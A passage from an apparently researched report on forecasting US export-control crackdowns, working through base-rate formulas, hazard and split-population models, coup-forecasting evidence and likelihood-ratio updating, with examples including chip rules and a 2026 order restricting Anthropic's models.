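Many different rates could have produced the same record. A run of three and a half years without a tightening is very likely if the true rate is 0.05 a year, and it still happens about one time in four if the rate is 0.4. So the forecaster takes every possible rate, weights each by how well it fits the record, and averages the probabilities they imply. The weight from the record is proportional to λ^k × e^(−λT), where λ is the annual rate and k is the number of tightenings in T years.

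The average also needs a starting weight for each rate, called a prior, and this is where the 0.5 comes from. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a general recipe for priors, which gives 1/√λ for a count of events. Multiplying that by the weight from the record gives λ^(k−0.5) × e^(−λT), which is a gamma distribution. The average of e^(−λt) over this distribution is (T/(T+t))^(k+0.5), the chance of no event. Jeffreys's recipe has the advantage that the forecast is the same whether one thinks in events per year or in years between events.

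The 0.5 in the Jeffreys prior is a convention. *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (Kass and Wasserman) describes how Jeffreys stopped treating such priors as the one correct description of ignorance and came to see them as chosen by agreement. *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions* (Kerman) proposes 1/3 instead, because the usual choices distort estimates most when events are few.

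Laplace's rule of succession is the oldest answer to the same problem. After S successes in n trials, it puts the chance of success in the next trial at (S+1)/(n+2), as if the record contained one extra success and one extra failure. The rule works well for coin tosses, but time has no natural unit to count as a trial, so the forecast depends on the unit chosen. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region with no earthquakes for a decade. The chance of an earthquake in the next decade is 33% if the past decade counts as one trial, and 48% if it counts as ten yearly trials. Yearly trials would also undercount large tightenings of export controls, since a trial can record only one success and 2025 alone brought four.

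Sevilla and Erdil's solution has the same form as the formula above, with k+1 in place of k+0.5. They warn that it overestimates the chance of events that there is good reason to think are rare. The choice of number to add matters a lot with no events and hardly at all with eight:

| Added to k | No event in 3.5 years: next year | One event in 4 years: next year | Eight events in 4.2 years: next six months |
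|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 8% | 26% | 61% |
| 1/2 | 12% | 28% | 62% |
| 1 | 22% | 36% | 64% |

All of these versions assume that the government will eventually restrict the practice. Wagenmakers and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, point out that Laplace's rule gives zero probability to a pattern continuing forever, however long it has held, and that the biologist Haldane proposed an alternative in 1932 that does not. The assumption makes little difference to a one-year forecast. But after 3.5 quiet years, the formula with 0.5 gives a 61% chance of a restriction within the next twenty years. A forecaster who sees a 30% chance that the government will never act should cut that to 0.7 × 61%, or 43%.

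### One restricted model in four years

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the June 2026 order unprecedented, so the count before it was zero, excluding any letters that never became public. With k = 0 and T = 3.5, the formula gives a probability of 1 − (3.5/4.5)^0.5, or 12%, for the following year and 1.2% for the following month. These estimates would not have led anyone to predict the order, but a careful forecaster would have considered it a real possibility.

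By early December 2026 there had been one event in 4.0 years, which puts the chance of another across the industry in the next year at 1 − (4/5)^1.5, or 28%. For each of the three companies, the chance is 1 − (11.4/12.4)^1.5, or 12%. Counting the limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as a separate event would raise the industry figure to 43%, but the two cases look like one episode, and the earlier evidence on sanctions favours counting episodes.

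The 28% estimate is very uncertain. With one event in four years, there is a 90% chance that the true rate lies between about 0.04 and 0.98 a year, or a probability between 4% and 62%. The forecast should still be 28%, because that figure is already an average over the whole range. But because the range is so wide, new evidence should move the forecast easily. Another quiet year would lower it to 24%, while a second order now would raise it to 43%.

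When the count is zero, some people use the Rule of Three, which takes 3/T as the highest plausible annual rate after T quiet years. After 3.5 quiet years, that is 0.86 a year, or a 58% chance of an event in the next year. Using this upper bound as a forecast in order to be cautious is a mistake. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds can backfire when used in later calculations, and advises being "candid" rather than "conservative". A company that planned for a 58% chance of losing its foreign customers every year might never launch anything abroad.

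### Eight expansions since October 2022

The broader question is whether the United States will make any major expansion of its controls on chips or AI models in the next six months. The count includes every announcement that newly requires a licence for a whole product, class of customers or country, where the product is an advanced chip, the equipment or software for making one, or an AI model. Measures announced together count once. Additions to the Entity List do not count, nor do documents that only restate an existing requirement.

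| Announcement | Counted? | Reason for doubt or exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| First chip rule, October 2022 | No | It starts the clock |
| Extension to Macau, January 2023 | No | Fits the wording, but too small to be major |
| Second chip rule, October 2023 | Yes | |
| Third chip rule, December 2024 | Yes | |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Yes | Never enforced |
| Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20, April 2025 | Yes | One chip; sales approved that August |
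| Letters to makers of chip-design software, May 2025 | Yes | Lifted in July 2025 |
| Samsung and SK Hynix lose a general permission, September 2025 | No | Named factories only |
| Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | Yes | Covers far more than chips; suspended after six weeks |
| Guidance on Chinese subsidiaries, May 2026 | No | Restates a 2023 requirement |
| Claude models, June 2026 | Yes | Lifted after 18 days |
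| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Yes | |

The count is eight, excluding the October 2022 rule that begins the window. As Sevilla and Erdil explain, a window chosen to start with an event is certain to contain that event, so it adds no information about the rate. With eight events in 4.2 years, the chance of at least one more in the next six months is 1 − (4.2/4.7)^8.5, or 62%. The yearly rate is probably between 1.0 and 3.3, which gives a six-month chance of 40% to 81%.

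Official records support the count, though no single list matches it. GAO's *Export Controls* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, lists three key chip rules up to December 2024. Two of them were halves of the October 2023 package, which the eight-event list treats as one event. The Congressional Research Service's timeline of chip controls from October 2022 to September 2025 cites 13 Federal Register notices. Several are batches of Entity List names, and another loosened controls by extending a programme of pre-approved customers to data centres worldwide.

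That timeline also leaves out the two sets of letters from spring 2025, on the H20 and on design software, although the same report describes both in its main text. It therefore includes only three of the five counted events from the period it covers. Three more counted events came after the report's last update, on 19 September 2025. No official list covers the fourteen months since then, so the true count may be slightly higher.

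Dates need checking too. In its November 2026 extension of the stay, BIS dates the Affiliates Rule's publication to 30 September 2025 in one paragraph and 20 September in another. The Congressional Research Service dates the H20 control to May 2025 in a table but cites an Nvidia filing from April. A discrepancy of ten days or a month hardly affects a rate over four years, but it could decide whether a measure passes a thirty-day test of abruptness.

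Dropping or adding the doubtful cases changes the forecast considerably:

| Version of the count | Events | Chance in the next six months |
|---|---|---|
| Adding Macau, the Samsung and SK Hynix change, and a chip-factory rule issued alongside the Diffusion Rule | 11 | 73% |
| As listed | 8 | 62% |
| Without the Diffusion Rule | 7 | 57% |
| Also without the Affiliates Rule | 6 | 52% |
| Also without the H20 requirement and the software letters | 4 | 40% |
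| Only published rules still in force | 3 | 33% |

These are answers to different questions. If a forecasting question resolves "yes" only when BIS publishes a rule, then private letters don't belong in the count, even though they tightened controls. The forecaster should write the inclusion rule to match the wording of the question and accept the resulting number, rather than choose the row that feels right.

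The stay of the Affiliates Rule ends on 10 January 2027, well within the next six months, so the question's wording also has to make clear whether an automatic return of the restrictions counts as a new expansion. The base rate doesn't account for this deadline, so a forecaster whose question includes automatic returns should add it separately.

The assumption that events come at random and at a constant rate is only roughly true here. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) mentions press reports that BIS would update the chip rules at least once a year, and the first three rules did come about a year apart. If BIS follows a schedule, the risk is low just after an update and high near the next one. Six of the eight events have come since January 2025, at irregular intervals, so the rate may have risen.

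### Tolerances that did not end

The worst mistake in building a base rate is to look only at periods of tolerance that ended. Periods that continued are easy to miss because, unlike crackdowns, they produce few documents or headlines.

If governments restrict tolerated practices at a yearly rate of 10%, then over ten years they will restrict about 63 out of 100, after an average of 4.18 years, and leave the other 37 alone. Dividing the 63 restrictions by all 633 years of tolerance (63 × 4.18 + 37 × 10) gives the true rate of about 10%. Someone who studied only the 63 restricted practices would divide by 263 years and get 24%.

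The seven large US export control cases from 2019 to 2026 give too high a base rate, because the list includes only cases in which the government acted. Their periods of tolerance add up to 25.9 years, so seven events give a rate of 0.27 a year, or a 24% chance of tightening in any one year.

Encryption is a useful counterexample. For most of the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, the technology that keeps messages and payments secret, and officials also pressed for ways to read encrypted messages at home. In January 2000, the Commerce Department let companies export most commercial encryption of any strength after a one-time review, although the earlier dispute might have suggested a crackdown. Foreign sales have continued for nearly 27 years. Adding those years to the seven cases gives seven events in 52.8 years, which lowers the yearly chance of sudden tightening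 from 24% to 12%.

Controls on computers loosened as well. In the 1990s American companies needed a licence to sell computers above a set speed to countries such as China and Russia. Ordinary machines kept getting faster, so a fixed limit would soon have covered office equipment. The limit for civilian buyers in those countries was 7,000 million theoretical operations per second in 1996, and the government raised it repeatedly, to 85,000 million in 2001 and 190,000 million in 2002. Congress tightened the rules once, in 1997, after reports that American computers had reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. It required exporters to notify the government before many of these sales. A dataset of tightenings would therefore include the 1997 change but none of the increases in the limit, which did far more to shape the trade.

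Chip controls have moved in both directions too. Since January 2025 the government has made six of the eight expansions in the table. Over the same period it also loosened controls six times: it dropped the Diffusion Rule, lifted the software letters, approved the H20, suspended the Affiliates Rule, eased licence reviews and released the Claude models. The 62% figure is therefore the chance of a new expansion, not the chance that controls will be tighter overall in six months.

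Including one hand-picked survivor halved the rate, so the result depends heavily on who picks the cases. The remedy is to fix the list before knowing the outcomes and then follow every item. The Congressional Research Service report from September 2025 provides a ready-made list of six parts of the chip supply chain that were still open to China: some advanced chips and equipment through licensing, computing rented from third parties, older kinds of chip technology, research and open-source technology, materials, and training for Chinese staff.

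Fourteen months later, BIS had clearly restricted one of the six channels, rented computing. That is one event in 7.0 years of exposure (six channels for fourteen months each), and the formula gives an 18% chance per channel over the next year. This rate is probably still a little high for technology in general, because analysts list such channels when they already regard them as gaps. The count also leaves out the Affiliates Rule, which affected most of the channels for six weeks.

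### Choosing and combining reference classes

For the chance that the government will restrict another released AI model within a year, there are now several candidate base rates:

| Reference class | Record | Chance in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Released AI models | 1 event in 4.0 years | 28% |
| Chip supply channels still open in September 2025 | 1 event in 7.0 years | 18% |
| Seven ended tolerances plus encryption | 7 events in 52.8 years | 12% |
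| Any major expansion of chip or model controls | 8 events in 4.2 years | 84% |

The last of these is only an upper bound, since most expansions concern chips. Multiplying it by the share of expansions that hit a released model, one in eight, gives the first row again, but this is not independent confirmation because both figures rest on the same June 2026 order.

The class of released models is the closest match, but it contains only one event, and people became interested in the category because of that event, which probably biases the 28% upwards. The third class has more events but is a much weaker match, and it depends heavily on the decision to include encryption. The open channels are the best of the broader classes because somebody else drew up the list before the outcomes were known.

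The quickest way to combine two classes is to average their probabilities. Equal weights on 28% and 18% give 23%. A more careful method uses the broader class as the prior for the narrow one, in place of Jeffreys's 0.5. If the broader class has a yearly rate r, and the forecaster trusts it as much as m years of direct experience, the formula becomes:

P = 1 − ((T+m)/(T+m+t))^(k+rm)

The open channels have a rate of 1/7, or 0.14. If the forecaster treats that rate as worth four years of evidence about AI models, the exponent is 1 + 4/7, or 1.57, and the chance for the next year is 1 − (8/9)^1.57, or 17%. If it is worth only one year, the chance is 19%. The weight m is a judgement, but it makes little difference here. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends putting outside information into the prior when events are rare.

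A base rate between 17% and 28% is defensible. The lower end is somewhat better supported, because the upper end is based entirely on a four-year period with one surprise.

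## Whether long tolerance makes a crackdown more or less likely

The base-rate formulas assume that the risk of a crackdown stays the same however long the government has tolerated a practice. Many people who follow policy disagree. Some think pressure builds during a long tolerance, so a crackdown becomes overdue. Others think a government that has ignored something for twenty years evidently doesn't mind it. Each belief corresponds to a model of the hazard rate, which is the chance per year that tolerance ends, given that it has lasted until now.

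### Rising, constant and falling hazards

The Weibull model can represent both beliefs, depending on the value of one parameter:

h(t) = (p/s) × (t/s)^(p−1)

Here t is the length of the tolerance so far in years, s sets the time scale (63% of tolerances end within s years), and p sets the direction. If p is above 1, the hazard rises with time, and if p is below 1, it falls. If p equals 1, the hazard is always 1/s, which is the constant rate behind the base-rate formulas. With s at 10 years, the chance of a restriction in the next year is:

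| Quiet years so far | p = 2 | p = 1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10% | 12% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| 10 | 19% | 10% | 5% |
| 20 | 34% | 10% | 3% |

The friction model, in which officials do nothing until pressure passes a threshold, is an extreme case of a rising hazard.

The seven large US export control cases seem to support the idea that a crackdown becomes more likely the longer tolerance lasts. Tolerance lasted between 0.9 and 7.6 years in these cases, and the best-fitting Weibull model has a shape parameter p of about 1.55 and a scale parameter s of 4.1 years. Under this model, a practice that has been tolerated for ten years has a 47% chance of being restricted in the next year.

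Including the ongoing tolerance of encryption exports halved the base rate, and it also reverses this conclusion. The best fit then has p of about 0.82 and s of 7.0, and the chance of a crackdown after ten quiet years drops to 10%.

Neither estimate is precise. The 90% range for p is roughly 0.9 to 2.6 without encryption and 0.5 to 1.3 with it, so both are consistent with a constant hazard. Estimates of p from so few cases also tend to be too high.

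The Weibull hazard can't rise and then fall, but this may be the most realistic pattern for a new technology, because officials take a few years to notice it and it later gains influential users. A log-normal model allows this pattern. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026), which studies how long facts in a database stay current, found that the log-normal fitted better than the Weibull in every experiment, but kept the Weibull because its shape parameter, p, is easy to interpret. That makes p useful for thinking about the problem, but it doesn't justify trusting a Weibull forecast far beyond the longest tolerance in the data.

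### Practices that governments will never restrict

The split-population model assumes that some practices are at risk of restriction and the rest are not. R Project's *Split-Population Duration (Cure) Regression* (2024), a software manual, traces such models to work from 1949 and 1952, and gives the example of cancer patients whom treatment has cured. If c is the share of practices that are never at risk and λ is the yearly rate for the others, then after t quiet years the hazard is:

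h(t) = λ × (1−c)e^(−λt) ÷ [c + (1−c)e^(−λt)]

Suppose half of all practices are never at risk and the rest face a 10% annual rate of restriction. After 20 years, 13.5% of the at-risk practices remain unrestricted. They make up 6.8% of the original total, alongside the 50% that were never at risk, so the chance that a surviving practice is at risk is 6.8 ÷ 56.8, or 12%. The average hazard for surviving practices therefore falls from 5% a year at the start to 3.8% after five years, 2.7% after ten and 1.2% after 20.

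Over those 20 years, the forecaster became more confident that this practice belongs to the safe group, but no practice became safer. New information can quickly undo that confidence. If officials do something they would have no reason to do for a practice they intended to leave alone, such as drafting a licensing rule for it, the forecast should return most of the way to 10%.

The weak point is the estimate of c, the share of practices that are never at risk of restriction. Each restricted practice contributes (1−c) × f(t) to the likelihood, where f(t) is the probability density of a restriction at time t for a practice at risk. Each practice that is still free contributes c + (1−c) × S(t), where S(t) is the probability that a practice at risk would have stayed free that long. Fitted to the seven export control cases and encryption, with a constant restriction rate λ for practices at risk,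 the model gives c = 1/8 and λ = 27% a year. The 1/8 is the proportion of survivors on the list. If the researcher had thought of seven survivors as old as encryption instead of one, the estimate of c would have been 1/2.

### Why old practices look safer than they are

If tolerated practices differ in their hazard of a crackdown, the average hazard among those still tolerated falls over time, even if none is immune. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) credits Vaupel and Yashin (1985) with showing that a population's overall hazard declines when its members have constant but different hazards. This happens because the members most at risk drop out first.

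The average hazard can fall even if the hazard for every practice is rising. This could happen, for example, if half of all practices start with a hazard of 30% a year that rises by one percentage point annually, and the other half start at 2% and rise by 0.2 points annually.

| Quiet years | Hazard of the riskier half | Hazard of the safer half | Riskier practices as a share of survivors | Average hazard |
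|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 2% | 50% | 16% |
| 5 | 35% | 3% | 18% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 40% | 4% | 4% | 5.4% |
| 20 | 50% | 6% | 0.1% | 6.0% |

An analyst who saw only the last column would conclude that practices become safer for ten years, but none of them do. The average then rises once almost all the riskier practices have gone. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) proves that a similar fall and rise happens in a mixture where one group's hazard is constant and the other's rises.

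Uncertainty about one practice's hazard has the same effect as differences in hazard between many practices. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) examines the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have longer futures. Suppose the hazard is constant but unknown, with every value from zero to some maximum equally plausible. As quiet years accumulate, high values become less plausible, and the estimated hazard approaches 1/t, where t is the number of quiet years. After 20 quiet years it is about 5% a year, with an even chance that tolerance lasts another 20. The base-rate formula with Jeffreys's prior works similarly, and after 20 quiet years it gives a 2.4% chance for the next year.

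Ord also worked out when this reasoning fails. The effect persists if the hazard grows as a power of time, as in the Weibull model, but disappears if the hazard grows exponentially, as human mortality does in old age. It also fades if the hazard cannot be close to zero. A forecaster who is sure that every tolerated practice faces at least a 5% yearly risk should therefore never forecast less than 5% a year, however long the tolerance has lasted.

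Pooled data therefore cannot settle whether tolerance makes a crackdown more likely. *Separating the signal from the noise* (2017), a study of death rates at old ages, explains that researchers can estimate only the hazard of a whole population, and that very different sets of individual hazards can produce the same population hazard. Statisticians often correct for hidden differences with a frailty model, which gives each case its own multiplier on a shared hazard curve. But *Rethinking Individual Risk and Aggregation in Survival Analysis* (2026) points out that this model cannot represent a mix of cases whose risk comes early and cases whose risk comes late, and the two beliefs about tolerance disagree about when the risk comes.

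Ord's solution is to inspect each object directly or observe the same object repeatedly. Forecasters of technology controls can inspect directly by reading hearings and draft rules, but they mostly can't observe repeatedly, because governments rarely tolerate and restrict the same practice several times under similar conditions.

A forecaster can still weight several models and adjust the weights as quiet years pass. For example, three models could start with equal weight: the Weibull with p = 2 and s = 10, a constant hazard of 10% a year, and the split-population model above. The forecaster then multiplies each model's weight by the probability of the observed quiet period under that model.

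| Quiet years | Weight on rising hazard | Weight on constant hazard | Weight on split population | Chance of a restriction in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 5% |
| 5 | 36% | 28% | 37% | 8% |
| 10 | 26% | 26% | 48% | 9% |
| 20 | 3% | 19% | 79% | 4% |

Under these assumptions, the forecast probability of a crackdown rises modestly for about ten years and then falls. Under the rising-hazard model, 20 quiet years had only a 2% chance of occurring, so a quiet period that long is evidence against the model even as it raises the model's forecast. This result depends on s. If s is 40 years rather than ten, pressure builds more slowly, 20 quiet years are unsurprising, and the rising-hazard model keeps most of its weight.

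### When one restriction raises the chance of the next

The rate can also jump because of events. In a self-exciting process, often called a Hawkes process, each event temporarily raises the chance of another, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. The yearly rate at time t is:

λ(t) = μ + the sum over past events of α × β × e^(−β × time since that event)

The inputs are the dates of past events and three parameters. The baseline rate is μ, the average number of further events that each event directly triggers is α, and β controls how quickly the effect fades. The output is a rate for every future day, from which the forecaster can calculate the chance of an event in any period.

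Suppose the background rate μ is 1 event a year, each event directly triggers α = 0.5 more on average, and the decay rate β is 4 a year, so the triggered events come three months later on average. The long-run rate is μ ÷ (1−α), or 2 a year, close to the pace of major US expansions of chip and AI controls since October 2022. Just after an isolated event the rate is 3 a year, after three months it is 1.7, and after a year it is almost back to 1. The chance of another event in the next three months is therefore 43% right after an event and 22% after a long quiet period, compared with 39% in both cases if the rate were a constant 2 a year.

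Porter and White (2012), in *Self-Exciting Hurdle Models for Terrorist Activity*, built a model of this kind for terrorist attacks in Indonesia. Between 1994 and 2000 there were 250 attacks on 158 days, and those days clustered more than trends and seasons could explain. The model uses only the dates and numbers of past attacks, with no information about politics or policing, to estimate the probability of an attack on each day and the expected wait until the next.

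Technology controls offer far fewer dates than that. *Learning Hawkes Processes from a Handful of Events* (Salehi, Trouleau and colleagues, 2019) warns that fitting these models to short records in the usual way risks overfitting, or mistaking chance patterns for real ones. With ten events, a single pair that falls close together by chance can produce a large α.

The eight major US expansions show no clustering. The seven gaps between them average 5.3 months, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. If events came at random at a constant rate, the standard deviation would be about the same as the average, and clustering would push it higher. Seven gaps are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but they don't justify setting α much above zero for this series. Clustering is more likely in rounds of sanctions, since one government's measures often prompt others within days.

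### Permissive and restrictive periods

A regime-switching model assumes that the government is in one of two hidden states, permissive or restrictive, and that restrictions are more frequent in the restrictive one. It uses the event dates, a rate for each state and the chance of moving between states to calculate the probability that the government is currently in each state and a forecast that averages over both.

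The eight-month halt in Entity List additions after the US-Chinese truce of October 2025 shows how a long lull can change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster had thought at the time that there was a 10% chance the truce had stopped additions and a 90% chance they would continue at random, at the old average rate of one every 35 days.

| Days without an addition | Chance that BIS has paused | Chance of an addition in the next 35 days |
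|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 57% |
| 70 | 45% | 35% |
| 105 | 69% | 20% |
| 140 | 86% | 9% |

A constant rate would have given 63% throughout. This forecaster would have been mostly convinced of a pause by mid-February 2026, four months before the eight-month mark.

This example leaves out how long the pause will last, which is what a forecaster would most want to know by then. Ten or twenty events usually include only one or two changes of state, and one truce is not enough to estimate how long truces last on average. The forecaster has to get that figure from judgement or from other disputes.

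Small samples also make it hard to tell regime switching from self-excitation. Six of the eight US expansions have come since January 2025. The government could have entered a more restrictive state (regime switching), or each measure could have prompted the next (self-excitation). The two explanations give different forecasts after a quiet year. Under self-excitation, the effect of old events has faded and the rate is back at its baseline. Under regime switching, the forecaster has to weigh the quiet year against other evidence about the state, such as who is in charge and what they have said.

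Zhang's account of Chinese regulation, in which officials hold back until the leaders signal a change, is essentially a regime-switching model.

### How split-population models did on coups and uprisings

The closest tested use of these models is forecasting irregular changes of national leadership, such as coups, successful uprisings and assassinations. Like crackdowns, these changes are rare and sudden, and some countries are hardly at risk of them. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) presents forecasts produced for the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA.

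They used monthly data on up to 168 countries from March 2001 to March 2014. Only 45 of the roughly 26,000 country-months had an irregular change. They built seven split-population models on different themes, such as protest, finance and unrest in neighbouring countries. Each model relied mostly on slow-changing factors, such as national income, to estimate whether a country was at risk, and mostly on fast-changing ones, such as protests, to estimate when a change would come. They then averaged the seven, giving more weight to models that had been accurate and that differed from the others. The model of unrest spreading from neighbours received 68% of the weight.

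The combined model ranked countries well on data from May 2012 to March 2014 that had not been used to build it. Given a random month with an irregular change and a random month without one, it had an 84% chance of assigning the higher probability to the month with the change, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure rose to 96% when the months were combined into years. The monthly test contained only eight changes, however, so one or two different outcomes could have shifted the 84% figure noticeably.

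Picking out individual events was much harder. With a low alarm threshold, the model caught 22 of 44 changes over the whole period but raised 2,199 false alarms, so about 1% of its alarms were right. A higher threshold cut the false alarms to 77, but the model then caught only four changes. Of the 77 false alarms, 38 were within six months of an irregular change, so the model often identified the right country but the wrong month. Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging such a model, because always predicting "no change" would be right 99.8% of the time.

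The forecasts for April to September 2014 put Ukraine first at 28%, followed by Bosnia and Herzegovina at 19%, Yemen at 10%, Egypt at 7% and Thailand at 6%. Thailand's army staged a coup on 22 May. Thailand was fourth, at about 9%, in the report that the research group Predictive Heuristics had originally delivered two weeks earlier, according to its blog post *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014).

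A reader objected that 9% meant a 91% chance of no change. Beger replied that 9% was 50 times the base rate, but that compared a six-month forecast with a one-month base rate of 0.17%. The six-month base rate is about 1%, so the forecast was about nine times the base rate. That is still useful, but a single success at 9% can't show that the probabilities were right. The twenty highest forecasts in the later version add up to about 1.2 expected changes, so one coup among those countries is roughly what the model implied.

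The forecast for January to June 2015 ranked Yemen only 33rd, and its president resigned in January. A year earlier, the model had ranked it third. Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015) traced the drop to three changes: adding data from the 1990s, revising the models and replacing some suspicious estimates of how much of Yemen's population was excluded from power. Undoing only one or two of them did not restore the high ranking. If a model with 45 events was this sensitive, one fitted to eight expansions of export controls would be far more sensitive.

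There is still some evidence that it helps to separate the countries at risk from the rest. *Splitting It Up* (Beger, Hill and colleagues, 2017) applies this method to military coups and reports that it can predict considerably better than ordinary duration models when some cases really are immune. For technology controls, the sensible approach is to keep this structure but fill in the numbers by judgement, estimating separately whether the practice is at risk at all and how soon a restriction would come if it is.

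The study also gives a reason to be cautious about the first of those estimates. Beger, Dorff and Ward followed the convention of coding every spell without an irregular change as not at risk, and they acknowledged that some of those countries might later have an irregular change. A forecaster who used the same convention for AI models on 11 June 2026 would have coded them as not at risk.

### Which model suits which control

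| Kind of control | Suitable model | Effect of another quiet year on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Workarounds for a rule that BIS enforces, such as redesigned chips | Weibull with p above 1 | Raises it |
| Practices that the government has never restricted, such as sales of hosted AI models before June 2026 | Split population | Lowers it |
| Sanctions after an invasion or similar shock | Hawkes process | Returns it to the baseline |
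| Entity List additions and Chinese platform regulation | Regime switching | Lowers it until the leaders' attitude changes |

A rising hazard, meaning that a crackdown becomes more likely the longer tolerance lasts, fits workarounds to chip rules because BIS tends to revise those rules every year or two. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a practice that no agency is responsible for restricting. For measures tied to a published deadline, such as the suspended Affiliates Rule, the date matters more to a forecast than any of these models.

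The right forecasting model can change when the government acts. Before June 2026, one could reasonably think that the United States might never restrict an AI model already on sale, and each year without a restriction made that more plausible. The order against Anthropic's models showed that such products were not immune. Commerce has since lifted the order, so companies have no standing rule to work around. A constant rate with wide uncertainty now fits better than a split-population model, as does a regime-switching model if the forecaster has good information about officials' attitudes.

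## Warning signs and how far each should move a forecast

Base rates and hazard models use only the dates of past restrictions, so a forecaster who relies on them alone ignores the news. Leaked drafts, hearings and resignations can justify moving a forecast away from its base rate, though usually by less than a reader of the headlines would expect.

### Updating by likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio measures how far a warning sign should move a forecast. It is the share of tightenings that the sign precedes, divided by the share of other periods in which the sign appears. To apply it, the forecaster converts the initial probability into odds (the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back into a probability.

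Suppose the starting forecast is 12%, the base-rate estimate in early June 2026 of the chance that the government would restrict a released AI model within a year. The odds are 0.12 ÷ 0.88 = 0.136. A sign that is four times as common before tightenings as at other times multiplies the odds by four, to 0.545, which gives a new probability of 0.545 ÷ 1.545, or 35%.

Even after a strong sign appears, the forecast stays below 50% because only 12 out of 100 periods end in a tightening. If the sign appears before 60% of tightenings, it appears in about 7 of those 12 periods. If it also appears in 15% of the other 88, that adds about 13 false alarms, so only about 7 of its 20 appearances come before a tightening. The sign's absence multiplies the odds by 0.40 ÷ 0.85, which lowers the forecast from 12% to 6%.

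A second sign with a ratio of 4 would raise the forecast from 35% to 69%, but only if it is separate evidence. Two newspapers reporting the same draft count as one sign.

It is often easier to count how many times a tightening followed the sign, then divide the odds after the sign by the base odds to get the likelihood ratio. Based on the chip supply channels still open in September 2025, the chance that the government would restrict any one of them was 18% a year, which is about 10% over six months, or odds of 0.11. If a restriction followed a sign within six months half the time, the odds after the sign would be 1 and the ratio would be 9.

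### Why signs look better in hindsight

Ecologists have proposed statistical warning signs for sudden collapses, such as the death of a coral reef. In theory, a system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so measurements of it should swing more widely (higher variance) and each should look more like the one before (higher autocorrelation).

*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows how testing these signs on historical collapses can mislead researchers. Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a threshold, and held conditions constant so that no tipping point was approaching. By chance, 266 of 1,000 simulated populations still collapsed. Variance and autocorrelation were more likely to rise just before those collapses than in the simulations as a whole.

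When a population collapses by chance, it does so through a quick run of bad steps, which looks like a trend. Most populations that start such a run recover, but a researcher who studies only collapses never sees the recoveries.

The prosecutor's fallacy is mistaking the chance of the evidence if a suspect is innocent for the chance that the suspect is innocent given the evidence. The policy version is confusing the share of tightenings preceded by a sign with the share of signs followed by a tightening. Every export control goes through drafting and meetings, so anyone who studies only finished controls will find drafts and meetings before all of them. Suppose congressional hearings took place before 80% of tightenings but also in 70% of quiet periods. The likelihood ratio would be 1.14, so a hearing would raise a 12% forecast to only 13.5%.

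The ecological signs are weak even in a fair test. In the simulations of Boettiger and Hastings' *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), a variance-based method that caught 90% of approaching collapses also raised an alarm in 49% of stable systems. A more elaborate statistical method had a false alarm rate of 55%. The ratios of detection rate to false alarm rate are 1.8 and 1.6, which would raise a 12% forecast to 20% and 18%.

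To avoid this bias, a forecaster should list every known appearance of a sign and then check what followed.

### Private letters and new readings of old rules

Private letters gave good warning of the October 2022 chip rule. In late July the chip-equipment makers Lam Research and KLA told investors that the government was widening its limits on sales to Chinese factories. On 26 August the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its best AI chips to China, and Nvidia disclosed this five days later. The press reported in mid-September that Commerce would turn the letters into regulations the following month. BIS released the rule on 7 October, six weeks after the letter to Nvidia.

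According to Just Security, such letters are often precursors to broader public restrictions, but the record since 2022 is mixed. In November 2024 Commerce ordered the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC by letter to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, and a public rule on chip factories followed in January 2025. No matching public rule followed the 2025 letters on Nvidia's H20 chip and on chip-design software, or the June 2026 letter to Anthropic. Overall, a matching public rule followed in two of five episodes, which gives a raw ratio of 6.

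Both successes came under the Biden administration. The Trump administration has tended to use letters instead of rules, so a ratio of about 3 is safer now. The count also covers only letters that became public.

Officials can also announce that an old rule already covers a practice, as BIS did in its guidance of 31 May 2026 on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), the AI Diffusion Rule had moved some licence requirements to a different part of the regulations, and after Commerce stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, some companies assumed that the older requirements had lapsed too. An anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington on 29 May, and BIS published its guidance two days later, on a Sunday. BIS maintained that the requirement had applied since November 2023, while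 some officials privately disagreed.

Guidance like this shows that officials have noticed a gap and are embarrassed by it. It can also push companies towards the next workaround. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* noted that data centres could keep using chips they already had, so Chinese companies could still rent them. The remote-access rule followed five and a half months later.

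Guidance has also predicted timing poorly. In May 2025 BIS warned that existing rules on military uses could apply to foreign data centres where Chinese companies train AI models, but no general restriction on renting followed for 18 months. With one success in two cases, the evidence supports a likelihood ratio of at most about 2.

### Bills and leaked drafts

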